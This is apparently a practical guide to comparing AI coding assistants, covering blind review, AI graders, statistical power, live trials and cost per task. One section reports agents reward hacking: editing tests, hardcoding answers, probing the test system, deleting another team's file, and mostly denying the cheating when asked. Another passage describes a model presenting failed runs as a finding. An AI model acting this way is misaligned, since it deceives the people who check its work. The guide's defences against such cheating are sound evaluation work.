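Before the blind review, someone has to remove tool names from comments and commit messages, put all the descriptions into one format and shuffle the patches. The patches should include some of the original human fixes. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of such fixes, so an assistant's acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the human rate. Reviewers should not judge their own patches, and older tasks are better because reviewers are less likely to remember the fix.

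Twenty human patches give only a rough baseline. If reviewers accept 80% of them, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 9 percentage points. The team can also give some patches to two reviewers independently. If the reviewers often disagree, the team should agree on clearer standards before it compares assistants.

### Checking an AI grader against people

Reviewing 100 patches from each of five assistants would take a team weeks, so many evaluators use a language model as the grader, as *sudo L7* does. Jain says Cursor's graders, which are also agents, score short and ambiguous tasks reliably, but doesn't give an error rate. A team should measure its own grader's errors by having the code's owners judge a random sample of the same patches.

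The owners should record their verdicts before they see the grader's. OpenAI used this order in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where engineers looked at the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they read the agents' automated analysis. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task. The audit covered benchmark tasks rather than patches, but the result suggests that an AI grader may find the main problem and miss others.

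The overall rate of agreement can be high by chance. If the grader and the owners each accept 90% of patches, they will agree on 82% of them even if their verdicts are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The grader's acceptance rates for good and bad patches, measured separately for each assistant, are more informative.

Suppose owners would accept 60% of assistant A's patches and 55% of B's. The grader accepts 90% of the good patches from both, but it accepts 10% of A's bad patches and 30% of B's, perhaps because B's explanations are more persuasive. A then scores 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and B scores 63% (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3), so the grader ranks the worse assistant first. Grading more patches wouldn't correct this. If the human sample shows such a difference, the team needs to change the grader's instructions or have people make the final decision.

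### How large a difference has to be

Suppose assistant A passes 60 of 100 tasks and B passes 66. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 points for A and 4.7 for B. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or about 6.8 points. B's 6-point lead is smaller than that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from B being 7 points worse to 19 points better, so the team has learned very little about which assistant is better.

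A paired comparison gets more out of the same runs. Because both assistants attempted the same tasks, the team can ignore the tasks that both passed or both failed and look only at those where they differed. If only A passed b tasks and only B passed c, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The table shows three ways the scores could be 60 and 66. The last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if a coin toss decided each disagreement.

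| Only A passed | Only B passed | Standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 6.8 points | 46% |
| 5 | 11 | 4.0 points | 21% |
| 0 | 6 | 2.4 points | 3% |

The first row shows what independent results would look like, and pairing gains nothing there. In the last row, B passed every task that A passed and six more, which is fairly good evidence that B is better. Pairing normally helps because the same tasks are usually hard for both assistants. The team has to keep the result for each task, because the two totals alone don't show which row applies.

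The team can estimate beforehand how many tasks it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,000 tasks with independent samples, or about 340 with paired results if the assistants disagree on 16% of tasks, as in the middle row. With thirty tasks, in the middle of Ganglani's range, it could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more if the assistants disagree on 30% of the tasks. A small team can realistically aim to eliminate clearly worse assistants and choose among the rest by price, speed and repair time.

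Repeated runs reduce the noise from an assistant's own inconsistency, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. In the middle row, the variance of the difference is about 0.156 per task. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from luck in individual runs and 0.056 from real differences in which tasks suit which assistant. Running each of the 100 tasks five times cuts the first part to 0.02 and the standard error from 4.0 to 2.8 points. One run on each of 200 tasks would give the same standard error with fewer than half as many runs, but the team would have to prepare another 100 tasks. Counting five runs on 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would wrongly give a standard error of 1.8 points.

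When a team compares many assistants, the winner has probably been lucky. If five assistants each have a true pass rate of 60% and their results are independent, the best score on a 100-task test will average about 66%. The team should run the top two again on new tasks before it signs a contract.

### Agents that game the grader

An agent can pass a task's tests without doing the job properly, which is known as reward hacking. It might edit the tests, write code that returns the expected answers only for the test cases, or find the answer in a file it wasn't meant to read. This makes a comparison between assistants unfair unless they all do it equally often. If B passes 66 tasks but cheats on 10 of them, and A passes 60 but cheats on 1, then A has done more tasks properly, 59 to B's 56.

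Models can differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

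The table shows some of the results. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
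| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge a model by who made it. The rates also depend on Gray Swan's scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. A team may see much more or much less cheating on its own tasks, but the spread is wide enough that the team should check.

Telling agents not to cheat helps but isn't enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% honestly. Under the strictest instruction, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even then, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.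 The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system, which a web filter wouldn't stop. These tasks involve finding a hidden piece of text, which makes a published answer unusually easy to use, so ordinary programming may offer fewer shortcuts.

Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated can't replace an audit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

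The surest protection against cheating is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. The team copies only the finished patch to a clean machine, restores any test files the agent has changed, and runs the hidden tests there. It should also log every command the agent runs and every file it opens. A second model can search these logs for suspicious steps, and a person can then read the flagged runs, a random sample of the others, and any pass that was surprisingly quick. The team can also include a few tasks whose tests contradict the request, so that an agent can pass only by ignoring the request. The team should count passes achieved by cheating as failures and report their number separately, since an agent that tampers with tests may also do so in everyday work.

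### How Epoch AI and Cursor test models on their own work

Epoch AI started testing models on its own work because good results on general benchmarks didn't seem to translate into economic effects. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* cites GDPval, where GPT-5.2 matched human experts while AI's effect on the economy remained small. Slow adoption could also explain this, but a company can avoid the question by testing models on the work it needs done.

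In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

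In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models against a list of criteria that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means failing the task, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. For example, they proposed promising research ideas but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

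One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why someone who knows the work has to review it. In a trial experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader that checked only whether the report had a clear main finding might have given it full marks.

Hong's November test, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same outcome. The October test had only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, so it can't rank models with similar scores, but it is good evidence that no model tested could do the whole range of work alone. It doesn't measure how much time an employee would save by starting from a model's draft. Much of the work also wasn't programming, and the leading models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks.

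Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks helps a test distinguish new models, but it also lowers the average score, so 65% after the removal may represent more ability than 65% before it. A team that wants to track progress should keep some old tasks and report their scores separately.

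Cursor also replaces tasks in CursorBench every few months as developers' use of agents changes. The tasks roughly doubled in size between the first version and the third. By November 2026, the benchmark had reached version 4.0, and LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) lists scores on it from 16.0 to 60.4 for 58 combinations of model and settings. Such a wide range leaves room to tell good models apart, whereas Jain found that Claude Haiku, a small model, could match or beat GPT-5 on some public benchmarks.

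Jain also reports that CursorBench's ranking matches developers' experience of the models in live use more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. Agreement with live use is the most important check on a private test set, but here the evidence comes from the company that built the test. Cursor also sells its own models, although Anthropic calls it an unusually neutral judge because it offers every major model. Many of the tasks come from its own engineers' work in its editor, so the ranking is most useful to teams that use Cursor for similar work.

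## Running a live comparison and choosing an assistant

A private test set can eliminate weak assistants, but it doesn't measure how much of people's time the remaining ones take up. To measure that, a team has to use them for ordinary work. As in METR's comparison of two models, nobody has to work without AI during the trial.

### Settling the question first

*Choosing measurement frameworks to fit your organizational goals* (D'Angelo, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to decide why they are measuring before deciding what to measure. Suppose the online shop now has 40 developers and must buy one of two assistants, P or Q, for all of them. Before the trial, the team writes down that it will buy the one with the lower cost per finished task, unless that one causes clearly more defects. It also writes down how long the trial will last, which tasks count and how small a difference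 must be for the team to ignore it.

Without such a rule, someone can usually find a measure that favours the assistant they already like. If P and Q were identical, the team comparing them on nine independent measures would have a 37% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference (1 − 0.95^9).

The main outcome should include everyone's time, not just that of the developer who wrote the code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. A trial that timed only the developers would miss that work.

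### Who uses which assistant

The team can assign tasks, developers, teams or weeks to P and Q by chance. Each choice invites a different bias.

| What the team assigns | Main advantage | Bias it invites | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Differences between developers largely cancel out | Developers hold back, split or abandon tasks depending on which assistant they draw | Record each task before the draw and keep all of them in the results |
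| Developers | Each person uses one assistant as in normal work | One group may be faster, and people who dislike their assistant may drop out or secretly use the other | Pair similar developers and draw within each pair |
| Teams | The results include effects on colleagues who review the code | Teams work on different products, and there are few of them | Compare each team with its own earlier results |
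| Alternating weeks | Everyone uses both assistants, and so do their reviewers | People save tasks for their favourite's week, and work carries over into the next week | Draw the order within each pair of weeks, and count a task under the week it began |

A trial that compares two groups of three teams can't reach the usual 5% significance level, however long it runs. Six teams can split into two such groups in only 20 ways, so even if all three teams with Q do better than all three with P, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, 10% of the time. Eight teams can split into two groups of four in 70 ways, which lowers the figure to about 3%.

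Alternating weeks have a similar problem, and a deadline or holiday can distort a whole week. Also, if P produces long changes on Friday, colleagues review them the following week, when the team is using Q, so a simple comparison of weekly hours would count the time spent reviewing P's changes as Q's.

Assigning tasks is probably best for the shop, since its developers do many small, separate jobs. It works less well if each job takes weeks or if switching between assistants is tiring. If the main worry is that one assistant will overload reviewers, assigning teams is better, provided there are enough teams.

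### Practice and missing tasks

Developers who have used P for a year will probably be slower with Q at first. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), from a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, calls this pattern a J-curve, in which productivity dips after a new tool arrives and later rises above its old level. The dip comes from learning the tool, checking more generated code, and adapting tests and approvals to the greater volume.

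DevOps Paradox's podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) puts the dip at one to three months. DORA itself treats the curve as a conceptual model and calls its depth and length unpredictable, so a manager who sees poor results in week six can't use the curve to tell a normal dip from a bad tool. The team should decide beforehand how long the practice period will last, perhaps three weeks with each assistant on tasks that don't count. If times with Q are still falling steadily at the end of the trial, the result understates what Q can do.

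Before she learns which assistant she has drawn for a task, the developer should record a short description of the task, its importance and a forecast of how long it will take. The task then counts toward that assistant's results, even if she gives up on the assistant and uses the other. Suppose developers finish 16 of 20 tasks with one assistant in an average of 20 minutes, and abandon the other four after 50 minutes each. If only finished tasks count, this assistant looks faster than one that finishes all 20 in 28 minutes each. Including the time spent on the abandoned tasks, it takes 32.5 minutes per finished task, which is slower.

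The records also show whether the assistants change what people work on. If they do, the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value can differ widely, as METR explains in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. This matters most when assistants are assigned to developers or teams, because those using P then have months to shift towards the work P does well. A product manager who doesn't know which assistant anyone is using can rate how important the tasks are.

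### Following the code after the merge

The trial should continue after the last change merges. The team should label each change with the assistant that helped write it, hide the label from reviewers, and follow the change for a fixed period, such as 60 days. It can then count how many changes someone had to undo, rewrite or repair.

An example in DORA's report shows how expensive a small rise in failures can be. A company deploys new software 50 times a year, 5% of deployments fail, each failure takes four hours to fix, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. Its 10 hours of downtime cost $1 million a year. With AI, the company deploys 56 times a year and 6% of deployments fail. If repairs still take four hours, downtime rises to 13.4 hours, which adds $344,000 to the annual cost. In a separate example, DORA values six additional features at almost $1 million a year, so the extra failures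 would cancel about a third of such a gain.

### What SPACE and DORA contribute

The SPACE framework, from 2021, can help a team avoid measuring only what is easy to count. It divides developer productivity into five parts: satisfaction and well-being, performance (whether the software works and helps its users), activity (counts of things such as commits), communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow (working without delays or interruptions). Teams using it are meant to measure at least three of these, with at least one measure from a survey. Commits, pull requests and lines of code are all activity, so a dashboard with all three covers only one part. In a trial of assistants, the time colleagues spend on reviews and a survey question about frustration would cover two more.

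DORA's measures cover the later stages, from finished code to working software. Harvey lists five in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three measure throughput: the time from commit to deployment, how often the team deploys, and how long it takes to recover from a failed deployment. The other two measure instability. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, and the deployment rework rate is the share that are unplanned and happen because of an incident. DORA added the rework rate in 2024 to test its researchers' view that the change fail rate was a stand-in for the amount of rework.

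If 4 of the shop's 50 deployments need an urgent fix, its change fail rate is 8%. The rate can help the team notice that something has gone wrong since the trial began, but they can't tell from it which assistant was responsible, because one deployment may include changes written with both. To find out, they have to trace each failure to the change that caused it. Harvey also recommends applying the measures to one application at a time, since a shop's phone app and its accounting system have very different normal rates.

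According to Harvey, speed and stability usually go together, and the best teams do well on all five measures. AI may weaken that connection. In DORA's 2025 survey, greater use of AI was associated with both higher throughput and more instability. The association with instability was the second largest of any outcome, after individual effectiveness. DORA infers that developers gain more time than they lose dealing with instability. That doesn't follow, because the survey's effects are in standardised units, not hours, so a small effect on one outcome can represent more time than a large effect on another.

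Neither framework was designed for AI assistants, but D'Angelo and colleagues suggest keeping existing measures as a baseline and adding a few, such as trust in the tool. They warn that automatic logs are less objective than people think, because tools record events differently and people still have to interpret the results.

### What developers at a bank count as productivity

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, asked developers at the American bank BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with GitHub Copilot and how much time it saved them. Of the nearly 3,000 who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between the answers was 0.34, so differences in time saved accounted for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied although they reported saving half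 an hour a week or less, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

The researchers then interviewed 11 employees, including three managers, and identified six things that mattered to them:

- whether developers can solve problems without asking colleagues or searching the web
- how much frustration and mental effort the assistant causes or removes
- how quickly and how well they complete tasks
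- how easily colleagues can review the code
- whether developers gain or lose technical skill
- whether they still feel that the code is theirs and know it well enough to repair it

Between them, SPACE and DORA cover mental effort, task completion and review, but according to *Beyond the Commit*, neither covers self-sufficiency, skill or ownership. Employers have practical reasons to care about skill and ownership. One interviewee pointed out that people who wrote most of a program themselves know where to look when it breaks. Another worried that newcomers would accept any code that worked without learning the technology behind it.

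Eleven interviews can suggest what to ask about, but they can't establish how common these worries are or whether they are justified. The study also covers only one bank and a version of Copilot from before agents became common there. Agents do more of the work unattended, so they may well raise greater concern about ownership. A month after a merge, a team could ask authors to explain the change or find a fault in it without help, which would test ownership more directly than a survey.

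Surveys are least reliable for measuring time saved. In Atlassian's survey, the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools are unlikely to have become that much worse, so the drop probably has more to do with who answered, what they expected or how they used the tools. A single satisfaction score can also hide mixed experiences. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, 2025) found that developers at one company felt both more productive and under greater mental strain during everyday work with AI.

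### A table of measures

Buyers should base their decision on only two of the measures in the table. Three others indicate harm and can override that decision. The rest help explain results, such as why people lose time with an assistant that writes good code.

| Measure | Use | Definition | Data source | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per finished task | Decides | Cost of everyone's time plus the tool, divided by finished tasks | Time records and invoices | What the organisation pays for finished work | Leaves out later repairs unless the team adds them |
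| Active human time per finished task | Decides | Minutes spent by authors and reviewers, including on abandoned tasks, divided by finished tasks | Task timers, checked against a sample of activity logs | Whether people save time | People running several agents may count the same hour twice |
| Review time | Warns | Colleagues' minutes per merged change | Reviewers' timers | Work that moves from the author to colleagues | Falls if reviewers stop reading carefully |
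| Rework rate | Warns | Share of merged changes that someone undoes or largely rewrites within 60 days | Project history | Code that was wrong or didn't fit | Counts rewriting caused by a change of plan |
| Later defects | Warns | Share of merged changes that cause a bug within 60 days | Bug reports traced to the change | Harm to users and future work | Rare, so a short trial can easily miss a large difference |
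| Merge rate | Diagnoses | Merged changes divided by assigned tasks | Code host and task list | How much work gets through review | Rises if reviewers become lenient |
| Latency | Diagnoses | Median and P95 time from request to usable response | Tool logs | Why people lose time or ignore suggestions | A long wait costs little if people do other work |
| Retention | Diagnoses | Share of generated lines still present at merge and after 60 days | Project history | How much generated code survives | Code that nobody reads survives too |
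| Satisfaction | Diagnoses | Answers to the same short survey every two weeks | Anonymous survey | Frustration and its causes | People can like a tool that saves them no time |

Active human time already includes review time, but review time needs its own row because time saved writing code can hide a growing burden on reviewers. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains report in which teams complained of pressure on reviews.

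The warning measures need generous limits, because a trial that shows no harm may be too small to detect it. If Q causes no defects in 40 tasks, its true defect rate could still be as high as about 7%. The team would need about 430 tasks with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Task times vary so much that even a useful saving is hard to detect. Statisticians usually compare the logarithms of the times, because a 15% saving is then the same size for short and long tasks. If the log times have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a typical task takes 30 minutes, about two thirds of tasks take between 13 and 67 minutes.

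The number of tasks needed with each assistant is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference in log time. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 15% reduction, δ is ln(0.85), or −0.163, which gives 2 × 0.64 × 7.85 / 0.0264, or about 380 tasks with each assistant.

Forecasts can lower this number because they account for some of the variation between tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6. If the correlation is the same for log times, adjusting for the forecasts removes about 36% of the variance (0.6 squared).

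| Reduction in time | Tasks per assistant | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 905 | 579 |
| 15% | 380 | 243 |
| 25% | 121 | 78 |
| 40% | 39 | 25 |

These figures treat every task as independent, but tasks by the same person tend to be similarly fast or slow. Suppose each developer does 20 tasks and the correlation between the log times of two tasks by the same person is 0.1. If the team assigns each developer to one assistant, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 1,100 with each assistant, which would take about 110 developers. If the team instead assigns each task to an assistant and everyone uses both about equally, differences between people cancel out and the number falls to about 340 with each assistant, which would take 34 developers. The shop has 40, so it can run the second trial but not the first. The calculation assumes that the assistants'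 relative speed is similar for everyone. If P suits some people and Q suits others, the team needs more developers, not just more tasks.

The drawback of log times is that they describe the typical task, while the shop pays for the total time. An assistant that saves ten minutes on most tasks but occasionally wastes a whole day could do better on log times and still cost more, so the team should also calculate the plain average.

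### What a small team can do instead

A team of eight people who each finish 20 tasks a month would need almost five months to complete 760 tasks, and by then at least one of the assistants would probably have changed. The team can still learn something from a trial of a month or less.

With 40 tasks per assistant, a true time saving of 15% has only about a 15% chance of producing a statistically significant result. But the faster assistant still has about an 82% chance of coming out ahead. If P and Q cost about the same and the team has no other reason to prefer either, it may as well choose the leader. It needs stronger evidence only if switching is expensive or a mistake would be hard to undo.

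The team can also reduce the variation by giving everyone the same tasks. Suppose each of the eight developers does four set tasks, two with P and two with Q, arranged so that four people do each task with each assistant. The comparison can then account for differences in task difficulty and developer speed. If this halves the standard deviation to 0.4, the 32 attempts are enough to detect a saving of about a third. At 40 minutes each, the attempts would take about 21 hours. However, the team would do the same work several times, and set tasks leave out most of the interruptions and vague requests of an ordinary week.

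Brandebusemeyer's study combined a controlled period like this with everyday work, and it recommends workshops and hackathons as settings for such tests. A small team could do the same with a one-day exercise followed by two weeks of normal use with each assistant. The exercise compares speed fairly, and normal use shows whether either assistant is impractical.

### Privacy and ranking people

A trial collects sensitive records. Prompts can contain customers' details, passwords or private remarks, and activity logs show when someone was away from the desk. The team should tell developers what it records and who can see it, remove names before analysis, delete the raw logs on a fixed date, and report results only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Some countries forbid employers to report on individual productivity. The team should also check what data each assistant's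 maker keeps.

Managers shouldn't use the results to rank developers, and the figures would be too unreliable for that anyway. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and 20 tasks each, two equally fast developers would appear to differ by 19% or more about half the time. In practice their tasks would differ too, so someone who takes the hardest bugs and helps everyone else with theirs could easily come last.

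Rankings also make the measurements less reliable. Harvey warns that teams game a measure once it becomes a target, and advises against using the measures to make teams compete. A developer who fears a low ranking can stop the timer early, avoid difficult tasks or approve a colleague's work without reading it. Viktor Farcic goes further on the DevOps Paradox podcast, where he says every technical metric is already gamed. That seems too pessimistic for a short trial in which nobody's pay depends on the result.

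### Updates during and after the trial

An assistant may change during a live trial, so the team should record the model version and settings for every task. If P changes halfway through, a trial that assigns each task to P or Q remains fair, because developers used both assistants side by side before and after the change. The team then has two smaller comparisons, and the later one is more relevant to the purchase. If the team alternated assistants by week instead, it would be much harder to separate the effect of the update from everything else that changed that week.

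Updates can matter a great deal, as the 1.8-fold speed-up between two Anthropic models in METR's pilot suggests. An old trial of P may therefore be a poor guide to the version on sale today.

Repeating the live comparison after every update would cost too much. The team can instead rerun its private test set, which mostly takes computer time, and repeat the comparison only if the scores, running times or prices change considerably. A contract of a few months makes it easier to act on the result.

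### Choosing between P and Q

A company can have good reasons to choose a model with a lower benchmark score. ByteDance switched to Diff Diffusion even though it scored 81.3% on a public benchmark of code edits, compared with 83.2% for the company's previous model. Diff Diffusion took 145 milliseconds per edit instead of 403. Xu and colleagues report that its best version also did better on the company's own tests, which were closer to its users' work.

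Suppose P passes 72% of the shop's offline tasks and Q passes 64%. Developers' time costs 1 euro a minute, and the live trial gives the following averages.

| Per finished task | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and giving corrections | 4 min | 5 min |
| Waiting without other useful work | 3 min | 2 min |
| Checking by the author | 14 min | 9 min |
| Repairing, or finishing by hand | 8 min | 11 min |
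| Review by a colleague | 12 min | 8 min |
| Active human time | 41 min | 35 min |
| Later repairs (4% of tasks, 120 minutes each) | 4.8 min | 4.8 min |
| Cost of people's time | €45.80 | €39.80 |
| Price of the tool | €3.00 | €1.20 |
| Total cost | €48.80 | €41.00 |

P succeeds more often, which saves 3 minutes of repair, but it writes longer changes, which take the author and the reviewer 9 more minutes to read. Q costs 7.80 euros less per task.

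To see how firm this conclusion is, the team can change one or two assumptions at a time.

| Changed assumption | P | Q | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €48.80 | €41.00 | Q |
| Developers' time costs 1.50 euros a minute | €71.70 | €60.90 | Q |
| P is free, and nobody loses time waiting for it | €42.80 | €41.00 | Q |
| 12% of tasks done with Q need later repairs, not 4% | €48.80 | €50.60 | P |

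The higher rate is realistic for expensive staff. DORA's example uses a salary of $176,000 including the employer's other costs, or about $98 an hour over 1,800 hours a year. Q remains cheaper even if wages are higher or P is free and instant, but P becomes cheaper once more than 10.5% of the tasks done with Q need later repairs.

A small trial can't rule that out. If 2 of 40 tasks done with Q need later repairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true repair rate is about 1% to 17%. If 15 of 380 do, the interval is about 2% to 6%, and the team can buy Q with some confidence. After the small trial, Q still looks like the better choice, but the team should take a short contract and keep counting defects.

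The choice also depends on which assistant the shop already uses. If it uses P, moving 40 developers to Q might take each of them 10 hours of setup and practice, at a total cost of 24,000 euros. At 20 tasks per developer per month, Q saves 6,240 euros a month, so the switch pays for itself in just under four months. If an update to P eliminates that saving after three months, the shop would have done better to keep P.
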